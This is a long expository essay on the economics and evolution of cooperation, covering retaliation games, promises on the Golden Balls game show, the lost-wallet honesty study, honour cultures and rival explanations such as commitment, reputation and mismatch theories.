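The effect of retaliation also depends heavily on whether its target thinks he did anything wrong. Reuben and van Winden studied a game in which one player can claim part of another's money, and the other can respond by destroying some of it. Players who took an amount they themselves considered unfair felt more shame and guilt, especially if they were punished, and later claimed less. But people differed considerably in what they considered fair, and someone who thinks his claim was reasonable may resent the retaliation and learn nothing from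 it.

People can also take out their anger on someone who has done nothing wrong. Battigalli and colleagues describe a handyman who hits his own thumb with a hammer and lashes out at his apprentice. Suppose he gets 2 on a good day and 1 on a bad day, and one day in ten is bad. On a bad day he can give up his remaining 1 to reduce the apprentice's 2 to nothing. If frustration makes him hostile to everyone, he does so when *t* is above 0.625. The researchers connect this with David Card and Gordon Dahl's finding that police receive more reports of husbands assaulting their wives when a local football team loses a match it was favoured to win.

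Such outbursts harm the innocent and can also make anger useless as a threat. In another of Battigalli and colleagues' examples, a responder who receives the greedy offer can accept his 1 and also make a bystander lose more than 3. If his anger is indiscriminate, he prefers this to rejecting the offer, because to him the bystander's loss outweighs the proposer's gain of 3. The proposer keeps her 3 and has no reason to fear his anger next time.

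The theft game shows how much accuracy deterrence requires. Suppose the owner retaliates against a thief with probability *p* and against someone who took nothing with probability *r*. Stealing is worth 6 − 10*p* on average and leaving the goods alone is worth −10*r*, so the owner deters theft only if *p* exceeds *r* by more than 0.6. If he retaliates against 80 per cent of thieves and 30 per cent of innocent people, stealing is still the better choice.

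Battigalli and colleagues also consider people who blame others only for what they did, or only for what they meant to do. Both kinds of anger spare the apprentice and the bystander. But anger that depends on intentions is easier to escape. A responder who is certain the proposer meant to be fair will treat a greedy offer as a slip and accept it, so a proposer who knows this can make a greedy offer deliberately. An owner who forgives accidents gives thieves a reason to claim they took his property by mistake.

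## Evidence from outside the laboratory

Most participants in the experiments described so far had only a few dollars at stake, and many were students. Critics object to laboratory games on both grounds, as Burton-Chellew and West note in *Correlates of cooperation in a one-shot high-stakes televised prisoners' dilemma*. Researchers have therefore looked for promises, temptations and insults outside the laboratory, where they have less control over what happens.

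### Splitting or stealing a jackpot

On the British television show *Golden Balls*, which ran from 2007 to 2009, four strangers competed for a jackpot and voted each other off until two remained. The two finalists talked briefly, and then each secretly chose a ball marked "split" or "steal". If both split, they shared the jackpot equally. If only one stole, that person took everything, and if both stole, neither got anything.

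van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, analysed the choices of 574 finalists. The average jackpot was £13,416 and the largest was £100,150. About a fifth of the finalists were playing for more than a typical British worker earned in a year. Chance largely determined the size of the jackpot, so differences in behaviour between large and small jackpots probably don't reflect differences between the contestants.

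Overall, 52.8 per cent of finalists chose to split. The figure was 73.4 per cent for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45 per cent as the stakes rose, with no clear further decline above roughly £1,500. With £20,000 in the pot, a contestant who splits gives up £10,000 if the other player also splits. If the other player splits 45 per cent of the time, splitting costs £4,500 on average.

A fixed guilt cost doesn't fit this pattern well. Someone who would pay £1,000 to avoid feeling guilty should split small jackpots and steal large ones, so the share who split should keep falling as jackpots grow. Guilt aversion fits better, because it ties guilt to the other person's disappointment. A player who steals from someone who splits gains an extra half of the jackpot, and the victim loses the half she was hoping for. Both amounts grow in proportion to the jackpot, so a person sensitive enough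 to split £2,000 would also split £20,000. But a dislike of unequal shares would have the same effect, and so would viewers' disapproval if it grew with the sum stolen.

The high rate of splitting for small jackpots is also odd, because £500 would be an enormous prize in a laboratory. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that it seemed trivial to people who might have been playing for tens of thousands. In the earliest episodes, before contestants could have watched the show, doubling the largest jackpot they might have won raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points. The temptation to break a promise may therefore depend on how large a sum seems, in addition to its actual size.

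### Promises in front of an audience

Just over half of the finalists explicitly promised to split. Those who promised were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who did not, after allowing for the stakes and for characteristics such as age and sex. No other factor predicted a contestant's choice as well. But every pair could talk, so there is no comparison group that was unable to make promises, as there was in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. Contestants who had already decided to split may have been more willing to say so.

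In *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas*, Turmunkh (2017) looked more closely at what 564 of the finalists said. Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder separated statements that a contestant could later explain away from those that a contestant could not.

| Kind of statement | Example | Contestants who then split |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and unconditional | "I will split" | 66% |
| Explicit but conditional | "I will split if you split" | 59% |
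| Implicit and unconditional | "I came here to split" | 58% |
| Implicit and conditional | "I want us to split" | 48% |
| None of these | | 32% |

The first four groups overlap because many contestants made more than one kind of statement. When Turmunkh estimated the effects separately, an explicit, unconditional promise raised the likelihood of splitting by 22 percentage points, and an implicit, unconditional one raised it by 12. Conditional statements did not predict splitting. *Malleable Lies* (2019), the published version of the study, also found less cooperation after conditional or implicit statements.

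Many contestants who planned to steal seem to have preferred a statement they could defend afterwards. A man who said "I came here to split", for example, can claim that he changed his mind. If lying had not bothered these contestants, they would have used the strongest words available, and those words would not have predicted who split. Their choice of words suggests that people are reluctant to lie outright even when thousands of pounds are at stake, though about a third of those who said "I will split" or something similar stole anyway.

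Contestants may have feared other people's disapproval as much as their own conscience. They chose in front of a studio audience and millions of viewers, who might include their families and employers. An excuse might ease a contestant's guilt, but it would also help him face his neighbours. Guilt, shame and concern for reputation all discourage a contestant from breaking a promise on television, and their effects cannot be separated using the show. Some contestants may also have worried about looking foolish for splitting, while those who expected the other player to steal could split and look generous without giving up any money.

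In a Dutch show with a similar final, Michèle Belot and colleagues found that promises were associated with cooperation when contestants volunteered them, but not when the host asked for them. Viewers heard both kinds, so fear of exposure alone doesn't easily explain the difference. However, honest and dishonest contestants might make the same promise when the host asks directly, in which case the promise wouldn't help predict who will cooperate, whatever the motive for keeping it.

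On *Golden Balls*, contestants were slightly less likely to split when the other player had promised to, though that difference could be chance. They may not have believed the promise, but believing it would also make stealing more tempting, because stealing wins money only if the other player splits. In a more direct test of whether people can spot cooperators, Belot and colleagues asked people to judge contestants from clips of the Dutch show. On average, these judges rated contestants who went on to cooperate only seven percentage points more likely to do so than those who didn't. This is weak support for Frank's claim that people can recognise a trustworthy stranger.

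### Lost wallets

In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal, David Tannenbaum and Christian Zünd studied whether people are honest when no one is watching. Their assistants handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at places such as hotels, banks and museums in 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent case that showed the owner's contact details, and the researchers recorded whether the employee who accepted it contacted the owner.

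Employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those containing a small sum, worth about $13 in the United States, according to the University of Michigan. Money increased reporting in 38 of the 40 countries. In Britain, Poland and the United States, the researchers also tried a larger sum, worth about $94 in the United States. Employees in those three countries reported 46 per cent of the wallets without money, 61 per cent of those with the smaller sum and 72 per cent of those with the larger sum.

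Concern for the owner explains some of this. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* reports that employees were more likely to write if the wallet contained a key, which only the owner could use. But such concern does not easily explain the effect of money. If an employee cares half as much about the owner's money as about his own, each extra dollar in the wallet makes returning it less attractive to him. For more people to return fuller wallets, something else must increase by more than the money does.

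The researchers explain this, in the abstract reprinted by Deutscher Präventionstag, by people's dislike of seeing themselves as thieves, which grows with what they stand to gain. Keeping a wallet with $94 in it feels like stealing, while ignoring an empty one is only careless. This dislike resembles guilt, and also the kind of shame that Tangney traces to a person's own standards. Fear of getting caught could also contribute, since an owner who has lost $94 is more likely to come looking for it.

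The employees didn't know they were in an experiment, which makes their behaviour more convincing evidence than a student's choice in a laboratory. But the researchers couldn't ask them what they felt when they decided. The employees were also at work, where a manager or colleague might find out what they had done. Ethics Unwrapped adds that the person handing in the wallet had apparently just chosen not to keep it, which may have encouraged the employee to be honest too.

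Others have criticised the study for measuring honesty by whether employees emailed the owner. China came near the bottom of the ranking, and in 2023 Qian Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment there. Few employees emailed in their study either, but the researchers recovered far more wallets than had been reported by email when they went back for them. Many employees had evidently kept the wallet safe and waited for someone to collect it. This undermines the ranking of countries more than the effect of money, because the original study used the same measure for wallets with and without money in each country. Still, part of the effect could come from employees taking more trouble over a wallet with cash in it, rather than from would-be thieves deciding to return it.

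The wallet study also raises a difficulty for the commitment theory. The University of Zurich reports that both economists and the general public expected people to return fewer wallets when the wallets contained more money. A conscience can win trust in advance only if others anticipate it, and people were more honest than others expected. The employees who returned wallets had also made no promise that their honesty could have made credible.

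### Insults and honour

Field evidence on anger is harder to interpret because retaliation outside the laboratory often benefits the person retaliating. Van den Assem and colleagues found that contestants whose opponent had earlier voted to remove them were about 21 percentage points less likely to split. That looks like resentment, but there were only 28 such contestants, and stealing could increase their winnings but not reduce them. In another game show, three contestants had to agree on who would take which of three unequal shares of a prize. *Standing United or Falling Divided?* (van Dolder, van den Assem and colleagues, 2015) reports that those who announced they would not back down did well relative to the others but did not take home more in absolute terms.

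In *Virtue is a grace*, Ridley (1996) retells Frank's example of a farmer who threatens to sue a neighbour for letting cattle stray into the wheat. The lawsuit would cost more than the damaged crop, so only a furious farmer would sue.

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen applied similar reasoning to the American South in *Culture of Honor* (1996). Thieves can drive off a herd in a night, and in thinly settled country the nearest sheriff may be too far away to stop them. A herder with a reputation for violent retaliation is therefore safer than one without. Nisbett and Cohen argued that herders from Scotland, Ulster and northern England brought this way of life to the South in the eighteenth century. On their account, the attitudes survived after most people had stopped herding, because a man who let an insult pass still looked easy to rob.

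The pattern of violence partly fits the idea that anger makes threats credible, since an effective threat has to be a threat to respond to a wrong. White southern men committed more killings than northerners during arguments, but not during robberies and other crimes. In surveys, white southerners were no more approving of violence in general, but they approved of it more as self-defence or as a response to an insult.

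In 1996 Cohen and Nisbett, with Brian Bowdle and Norbert Schwarz, tested how male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South reacted to an insult. An accomplice bumped into each man in a corridor and swore at him. Northerners were relatively unaffected, while southerners were more upset and showed larger rises in testosterone and in cortisol, a stress hormone. In one version, a second, very large accomplice then walked towards the student down a corridor too narrow for both of them. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, while those who had been insulted waited until he was about three feet away. The insult made little difference to when northerners stepped aside.

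The researchers decided at random whom to insult, so they could be confident that the insult caused the change. But they couldn't assign anyone a southern childhood, so family income, religion or some other difference might explain why southerners reacted more strongly. The second accomplice had done nothing wrong. Refusing to give way to him might restore a man's standing, but it could also be the kind of misdirected anger that weakens a threat.

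Later tests of the herding explanation have had mixed results. Rebekah Chu, Craig Rivera and Colin Loftin re-examined homicide in the rural South in 2000 and found no support for the claim that white men killed more often in herding country than in farming country. In 2014 the economist Pauline Grosjean found more homicide by white offenders in southern counties where more Scots and Scots-Irish had settled. She found no such link outside the South, which suggests that the tradition lasted where the law was weak. In 2021 Yiming Cao and colleagues compared societies around the world. Descendants of herders said they were more willing to take revenge, and their groups had more frequent and more severe conflicts. These comparisons cover far more people than any experiment, but they can't rule out other differences between herders and farmers as the cause, and none shows that vengeful families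 lost fewer animals.

### When the threat fails

Frank opens *Passions Within Reason* with the feud between the Hatfields of West Virginia and the McCoys of Kentucky. In 1882 three McCoy brothers fatally wounded Ellison Hatfield in a fight on election day, and his relatives captured the brothers and shot them. Kentucky charged the killers, but they lived across the river in West Virginia and stayed free for years. On New Year's Day 1888 a group of Hatfields and their allies burned down the home of the brothers' father and killed two more of his children. Kentuckians then raided West Virginia to seize the men responsible. Several went to prison and one was hanged.

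Both families had every reason to expect retaliation, yet the killing continued. Those who took revenge saw it as punishment, but its victims saw it as a fresh wrong. Ridley describes the massacre as self-defeating because it brought revenge on the killers. Rage may not fully explain the 1888 attack, however, since the attackers apparently also wanted to silence witnesses who could testify against them.

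A feud makes a hot temper much more harmful to an owner than it was in the theft game. In that game, an angry owner lost 10 if a thief misjudged him, and anger benefited him if thieves judged temper correctly more than 62.5 per cent of the time. If the thief's family then hits back and the owner loses another 10, anger benefits him only if thieves are right more than about 77 per cent of the time. If the feud goes on until he has lost 100, they have to be right about 94 per cent of the time.

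Famous feuds are also a biased sample. Historians can count the dead on the Kentucky border, but nobody recorded the thefts and assaults that fear of a family's temper prevented.

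## Three explanations of cooperation between strangers

Feelings that back promises and threats are only one possible reason why people cooperate with strangers or pay to punish them. About half of participants cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, according to *Humans expect generosity*. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of the many travellers who tip in a foreign restaurant they will never visit again, although the law doesn't require it and nobody they know is watching. Three explanations each trace such behaviour to a different benefit for people's ancestors.

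According to Hirshleifer and Frank's commitment theory, the traveller leaves money because he would feel guilty if he left nothing. He loses money by doing this when nobody can judge his character, but gains when people who can judge it choose him as a partner.

On the reputation account, people cooperate with strangers because their conduct may become known and affect later dealings. On the mismatch account, they cooperate in anonymous one-shot games because their psychology evolved where such encounters were rare. The three explanations lead to different predictions:

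| | Commitment theory | Reputation account | Mismatch account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should increase cooperation | Having made a promise | A chance that others will find out | Signs that the partner may turn up again |
| Effect of being certain that nobody will find out | Small | Large | Small, if old habits override what people know |
| Can strangers recognise cooperators? | Yes, well enough to choose partners | Mainly from what they hear about past conduct | They don't need to |

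### Mistaking a long relationship for a short one

*An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains one-shot cooperation* (Delton and Krasnow, 2014) describes a tired traveller at an airport who refuses to share a cab with a stranger. At a job interview the next day, he finds that the stranger is the head of the department. He would have lost little by sharing, even if they had never met again, but may have lost the job by refusing.

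Delton, Krasnow and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* (2011). In each generation, 500 agents met in pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by between 1.5 and 10, depending on the run. Some pairs played once and others repeatedly. Each agent received only an imperfect clue about which kind of encounter it was in, a number that tended to be higher in repeated encounters.

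An agent could defect in every round or play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, and each run lasted 10,000 generations.

Suppose cooperation gives the partner 3, and repeated encounters last ten rounds on average. If both agents cooperate, each gains 2 per round. If one defects against a tit-for-tat player, it gains 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. An agent whose partner plays tit-for-tat can therefore expect these totals:

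| | Encounter is one-shot | Encounter is repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 20 |
| Defect | 3 | 3 |

An agent loses 1 if it mistakenly cooperates in a one-shot encounter and 17 if it mistakenly defects in a repeated one. In one set of runs, an agent that thought an encounter was probably one-shot had a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. Its expected loss was 0.16 × 17 = 2.72 from defecting and 0.84 × 1 = 0.84 from cooperating, so it did better to cooperate, even though it would probably never see its partner again. With these payoffs, cooperating has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of a repeated encounter is above 1 in 18, or about 5.6 per cent.

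The calculation assumes that the partner starts by cooperating. If some partners always defect, cooperating when the chance of repetition is 16 per cent is still better than defecting, as long as at least 35 per cent of partners in repeated encounters play tit-for-tat. If repeated encounters last only five rounds on average, that share has to be about 78 per cent.

Delton and colleagues began with agents that never cooperated when they believed an encounter was one-shot. By the end, agents with that belief cooperated 87 per cent of the time when repeated encounters averaged five rounds, and 96 per cent when they averaged ten. In ten-round runs where clearer clues cut the chance of error to 7 per cent, the expected losses from defecting (1.19) and cooperating (0.93) were nearly equal, and agents evolved to cooperate 47 per cent of the time.

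In a second version of the simulation, agents always acted on their beliefs, but the amount of evidence they needed before believing that an encounter would be repeated could evolve. They evolved to need strong evidence before concluding that an encounter was one-shot. When the benefits of cooperation were modest, they cooperated in about 60 per cent of one-shot encounters and defected in only 1 per cent of repeated ones.

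One-shot cooperation did not evolve under all conditions. In the example above, if repeated encounters average only two rounds, either mistake lowers an agent's payoff by 1, so the agent should cooperate only if it thinks the encounter is more likely than not to be repeated. With even smaller benefits, cooperation fails in repeated encounters too. In the first version, the length of repeated encounters accounted for about a third of the variation in how cooperative agents became, and the clarity of the clues for only about 1 per cent.

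These agents have no feelings and cannot read each other's character. If the simulation resembles human evolution, generosity towards strangers could have evolved without anybody recognising a conscience in others. The simulation is less informative about promises, since the agents don't make any.

### Forgiving partners and other objections

A first defection against tit-for-tat can greatly reduce a player's total payoff, because a player who always defects afterwards never regains its cooperation. McNally and Tanner (2011), in *Flexible strategies, forgiveness, and the evolution of generosity in one-shot encounters*, objected that real people are more flexible. A hesitant player might defect at first and cooperate if the relationship continued, and a forgiving partner might overlook the bad start. In the ten-round example, a hesitant player with a fully forgiving partner gets 3 in the first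 round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 21. Cooperating from the start would have brought 20, so the first defection no longer lowers the player's total.

In *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, Delton and colleagues (2011) accepted that hesitant strategies might weaken selection for generosity but argued that these strategies would not reverse it. They also pointed out that people in experiments are often generous on the first move, which a hesitant player never is.

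In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation* (2013), Zefferman rebuilt the simulation with more strategies. Raihani and Bshary report in *Why humans might help strangers* (2015) that adding flexible strategies greatly reduced the advantage of one-shot cooperation and sometimes reversed it. Delton and Krasnow replied that in the runs where cooperation failed, defecting first was the best choice even for an agent certain that the relationship would be long. In those runs, an agent loses nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a short one, so their own model also predicts defection.

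That reply defends the logic of the model but leaves open whether a bad start to a relationship had severe enough consequences for our ancestors. Zefferman doubts that repeated dealings reliably favour cooperation. Almost any pattern of behaviour can be stable if partners expect to meet often enough and withhold cooperation from anyone who departs from it. He proposes instead that people evolved to learn the norms of their own group, and that groups with cooperative norms tended to outcompete other groups.

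Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, raise two further difficulties. First, the agents behave as an unbiased, rational player would given the same odds. In the worked example, an agent that cooperates at a 16 per cent chance of repetition isn't making an error, because cooperating is the better bet. Second, one-shot cooperation doesn't reliably evolve if agents can adjust as they learn how long a relationship is likely to last.

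The first point makes laboratory cooperation harder to explain. A player who believes the experimenter's assurance that he will never meet his partner again should defect, since the chance of another meeting is below 1 in 18. A player who cooperates either privately doubts the assurance or acts on odds that held for his ancestors but that he no longer believes.

### Cooperation that decays

In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) question whether repeated encounters can sustain cooperation even between regular partners. In their models, one player can transfer any part of an endowment to another, who can then send something back. Each transfer doubles on the way. A strategy specifies how much to transfer first and how to respond to each amount received.

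Cooperation often evolved when Efferson and colleagues allowed agents only to match what they received, always give somewhat more or always give somewhat less. The researchers then allowed what they call ambiguous reciprocity, in which an agent gives more than it received from a stingy partner but less than it received from a generous one. Cooperative strategies still spread at first, but they never lasted.

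Generous populations collapsed because they put little selection pressure on some parts of an agent's strategy. If everyone already gives nearly everything, it hardly matters how quickly an agent would raise a low transfer, so that speed drifts at random. Some of the resulting strategies are vulnerable to ambiguous reciprocators, which spread and then give way to agents that always return less than they received. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little or no difference.

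Competition between groups didn't reliably produce cooperation by itself either, because groups soon became too similar for it to have much effect. But cooperation often evolved when group members interacted repeatedly and groups also competed. Agents then returned generosity within the group and gave less and less to outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern among people in Papua New Guinea who played a one-shot game with members of their own and other groups.

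This evidence weakens the simplest form of the mismatch account, in which repeated dealings explain everything, although it doesn't favour the commitment theory over learned norms. Guilt could be what makes people generous within the group, but an outsider would then have less reason to count on it when she accepts a promise.

### The dispute over mismatch

Supporters of the mismatch account compare generosity in the laboratory with other reactions that suited an earlier environment. People fear snakes more readily than cars and overeat sugar and fat, which used to be scarce. Terence Burnham and Dominic Johnson defended this kind of explanation in *The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation* (2005), as did Edward Hagen and Peter Hammerstein in *Game theory and human evolution* (2006).

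Ernst Fehr and Joseph Henrich had argued against it in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?* (2003). Hunter-gatherers probably met strangers while trading, travelling and fighting, so they would have needed to treat brief encounters differently from lasting ones. People today do treat the two differently. Raihani and Bshary cite experiments in which people cooperated less when they would not meet again or when their dealings were about to end. In ultimatum games run by Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, most responders held out for larger offers when later proposers could see what they had accepted before.

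These findings rule out the idea that people can't tell a one-shot game from a repeated one, but not the version that Delton and colleagues modelled. Their agents estimated the odds that an encounter was one-shot as accurately as possible, and still cooperated in many that they thought were. Suppose 80 per cent of people cooperate in a repeated game and 50 per cent in a one-shot game. The difference shows that people have noticed the rules, but it doesn't explain why half of them cooperate in the one-shot game.

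Delton and colleagues add that a person can sincerely say he believes a game is anonymous while his behaviour depends on a different estimate of whether it is. They note that telling people a game is anonymous often isn't enough to make them selfish, but that they become less generous when the procedure visibly guarantees anonymity. This is plausible, but it makes the mismatch account hard to refute. If a hidden estimate can explain any amount of cooperation, researchers need a way to measure it other than by counting who cooperates.

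Burnham and Johnson also raised a difficulty for explanations based on competition between groups. These explanations predict generosity only towards members of one's own group, but a player in an anonymous experiment has no particular reason to assume that his partner belongs to his group.

The mismatch could also be much more recent than the Stone Age. People might learn from daily life that kindness usually benefits them and carry the habit into the laboratory. Raihani and Bshary cite work by David Rand and colleagues suggesting that people do bring such habits to experiments but quickly revise them to fit the game.

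### Pictures of watching eyes

If people are always half prepared for an audience, a picture of eyes might be enough to make them behave better. In 2005 Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler had people play a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Nearly twice as many gave something when the computer screen displayed stylised eyes. The following year, Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported that university staff put almost three times as much money into an honesty box for drinks in weeks when the picture above it showed eyes as in weeks when it showed flowers.

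A picture can't affect anyone's reputation, so these results seemed to support the reputation and mismatch accounts together. If so, people were protecting their reputations in response to a cue that used to mean somebody was watching.

Later experiments often failed to find the effect, including one by Raihani and Bshary themselves. In *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (2017), Stefanie Northover and colleagues pooled the available experiments in two meta-analyses. Eyes increased neither the amount people gave nor the share of people who gave anything. However, a 2019 meta-analysis by Keith Dear, Kevin Dutton and Elaine Fox found that watching eyes reduced antisocial behaviour, such as littering and theft, by about a third. Eyes might make people afraid of being caught without making them more generous, but the finding on antisocial behaviour rests on fewer experiments.

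A player who ignores a drawing may still care about their reputation with real observers, and Raihani and Bshary report that people are typically more cooperative in public than in private. But the pictures' failure to increase generosity removes some of the best evidence that concern for reputation operates automatically when nobody is there. It also removes a problem for rational models of generosity, which, as Zimmermann and Efferson had noted, could not easily explain why an irrelevant picture would make people more generous.

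### Punishment and trust

Third-party punishment might also protect a person's reputation. Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) suggested in *Third-Party Punishment as a Costly Signal of Trustworthiness* that people who punish unfairness show that they can be trusted. In their experiment, an onlooker saw one player refuse to share with another and could pay to punish the one who refused. A new player, who knew what the onlooker had done, then decided how much money to entrust to the onlooker.

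Players entrusted more money to onlookers who had punished selfish people, and those onlookers returned more. In another version, the onlooker could also help someone directly. Helping was better evidence of trustworthiness, so players paid less attention to punishment, and onlookers punished less often. A simple desire to see selfish people suffer would not explain this decline.

In the trust game described earlier, winning trust is worth 5 to an honest trustee and 9 to a cheat. Punishment can therefore signal honesty only if its net cost is below 5 for honest people and above 9 for cheats. Jordan and colleagues argue that the circumstances that make honesty worthwhile can also reduce the cost of punishing. Suppose punishing costs 10, but someone with many lasting relationships recovers 7 because his neighbours reward him or hesitate to wrong him, so his net cost is 3. A cheat who moves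 from victim to victim recovers nothing, so he is better off not punishing.

None of this directly explains punishment that nobody will hear about. In *Signaling When No One Is Watching* (2020), Jordan and Rand proposed that people use the rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake. They found that even in anonymous experiments, people reported more outrage at selfishness, and punished it more, when they could not share money themselves, which is when punishment would have been most useful as a signal if anyone had been watching. The pattern in punishment was stronger among people who tended to deliberate less.

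### Cooperating without looking

People who weigh what they would lose by helping may be less reliable partners than people who help without calculating. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak (2015) modelled this in *Cooperate without looking*. In each round of their game, an envelope contains a note of how much one player would gain by betraying the other. That player can open the envelope before deciding what to do, and the other player can see whether he does.

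Suppose each player gains 10 from every round in which he cooperates, and another round follows with probability 0.8. A partnership without betrayal is then worth 50 to each player, and betrayal ends it. The temptation to betray is 14 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. When the temptation is 100, a betrayed partner loses 100.

If he opens the envelope and finds 100, he is better off betraying her, because 100 is more than the 50 he gets from cooperating. A partner who looks therefore brings her a gain of 10 nine times in ten and a loss of 100 the tenth time, an average loss of 1 per round, so she is better off leaving as soon as she sees him look. Knowing this, he leaves the envelope sealed, because cooperating without looking earns him 50 and betraying her once earns him an average of 22.6.

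The player does well by not opening the envelope to find out how much he could gain by betraying his partner. An emotion that backs a promise also has to resist recalculation. Guilt that made a trustee unwilling even to work out what he would gain by betrayal could do this better than guilt that he weighed against the money. But his partner has to be able to tell whether he is calculating, and outside the model the partner can't do that by watching an envelope.

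In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (2016), Jordan and colleagues tested the idea by letting people check exactly how much it would cost to help someone before deciding whether to help. More people helped without checking when another player would learn how they had decided. People who helped without checking were trusted more than those who checked and then helped, and they proved more trustworthy when given money. A second experiment, which measured how long people spent considering the cost, had similar results.

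### Guilt as a way of protecting reputation

The three explanations overlap because one can describe a person's motive while another describes why evolution favoured that motive. A man might return money because he would feel guilty otherwise, and natural selection might have favoured guilt because people who felt it kept a good reputation. Delton and colleagues similarly suggest that people may have evolved motives to be generous even when they see nothing to gain, because such motives benefited them over many encounters.

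Fessler and Quintelier distinguish internal from external penalties, which helps to separate the two kinds of motive. In their view, someone who is indifferent between two options and picks one only to win praise has made no inner commitment to it. But breaking the same promise can bring both kinds of penalty, and guilt may last after the audience has left.

The explanations still make different predictions about when that guilt should fail. Guilt that evolved mainly to protect reputation should weaken as people become more certain that nobody will find out. If it evolved to make promises credible, privacy should matter much less than whether the person gave his word. The evidence is mixed. People give less in dictator games when they can see that their anonymity is guaranteed, but Deck and colleagues found no detectable change when they made Charness and Dufwenberg's promise experiment double-blind.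 Some people also turned down unfair offers in complete privacy. A single experiment that varied both promises and anonymity would test the explanations more fairly than comparing results from different games.

Researchers could also vary the chance of being seen separately from the chance of meeting again. In one condition, a player would know that outsiders will hear of his choice but that he will never meet his partner again. In a second, he would know that he may meet her again but that nobody else will hear of his choice. Compared with a private encounter between players who will never meet again, the reputation account predicts more cooperation in the first condition, and the model by Delton and colleagues predicts more in the second. The commitment theory predicts that a promise will increase cooperation even in that private, one-time encounter.

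Another test is whether people cooperate when the temptation to betray is unusually large. In the ten-round example, an agent that puts the chance of repetition at 16 per cent can expect about 2.9 from future rounds if it cooperates now. It should therefore give up 1 for a stranger but not 10, unless future rounds would have similarly high stakes. Guilt could still prevent betrayal if it grew with the harm done. The large jackpots on *Golden Balls* can't show which explanation is right, because the contestants had an audience.

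The commitment theory depends more than its rivals on strangers being able to read character. Reed and DeScioli describe an experiment in which players who smiled more before a prisoner's dilemma were more likely to cooperate, but their partners were not clearly more likely to cooperate in return. A better test would let people meet briefly and then choose partners without knowing each other's past conduct. If the theory is right, honest people should attract enough good partners to earn more than cheats.

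If people cooperate out of a habit suited to lasting relationships, they should also cooperate less as they play more one-shot games and learn that their choices have no later consequences. Contributions to public goods games usually fall over time, even when the groups change every round. But many people give less once they see others giving little. To find out whether the habit was fading, experimenters would have to hide everyone's choices until the end.

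## Whether a promise needs a felt cost or only a reliable disposition

In the trust game, the trustee's feelings affect the trustor only through the trustee's actions. A trustee who kept his word out of habit or principle would therefore seem as safe a partner as one who kept it to avoid guilt. Frank gives painful feelings a larger role, and some philosophers doubt that a being incapable of guilt could make a promise.

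### Two reasons to care about feelings

Frank favors guilt on practical grounds, because it counteracts the pull of immediate rewards and is hard to fake. A mere belief that honesty is in one's interest lacks both advantages, because a trustee can easily set it aside once he has the money, and anyone can claim to hold it.

The philosopher P. F. Strawson gave a different kind of reason in his 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. His argument is about moral responsibility in general, but it extends to promises. People who treat each other as responsible adults resent ill will, feel grateful for kindness and feel guilty when they wrong someone. Strawson called these responses reactive attitudes. People take an "objective" attitude towards someone they think incapable of ordinary relationships, and see him as a person to manage, treat or guard against.

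When a trustor holds a trustee to his word, she predicts what he will do, but she also resents it if he cheats her and expects him to understand why. On Strawson's view, she couldn't hold him to his word if he were incapable of guilt and didn't understand resentment, though she could still manage his behaviour.

### Keeping agreements because the disposition pays

David Gauthier defended the rival view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). His straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits him most at each choice. A constrained maximiser, by contrast, keeps a mutually beneficial agreement with anyone he expects to keep it too, even when he could gain by cheating. He needn't feel anything about keeping it. He is disposed to keep agreements because people who can tell what he is like will deal with him and avoid a straightforward maximiser.

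Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. With the trust game's payoffs, a reliable disposition to keep promises is advantageous only if trustors are right at least about 64 per cent of the time, the same accuracy that a conscience requires.

### Intending what one will have no reason to do

A person may see that a disposition would benefit them and still be unable to acquire it. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make the person painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks for the intention, and if it is there, the money is in the person's account by ten the next morning. They are then free to change their mind about drinking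 the toxin.

The man knows at midnight that by the afternoon he will already have the million or not, and that drinking can't change this. He will then have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. If he is planning to change his mind, he doesn't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. A person can't form one just because he would be rewarded for having it, any more than he can choose a belief for that reason.

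Gauthier's trustee faces a similar difficulty. Before he receives the money, a sincere intention to honour trust would be worth 5 to him. Once he has the money, he would gain 4 by keeping it.

The billionaire's contract forbids the man offered the money from using obvious remedies, such as hiring a hypnotist or promising someone who would never release him that he will drink the toxin. Kavka adds that the man could be helped by a promise to himself if he took pride in never releasing himself from such promises. He would then lose something by not drinking, so he would have a reason to drink. This exception supports Frank, because a trustee who would feel guilt worth 6 if he betrayed trust will likewise have a reason to honour it later, and so can sincerely intend to do so now.

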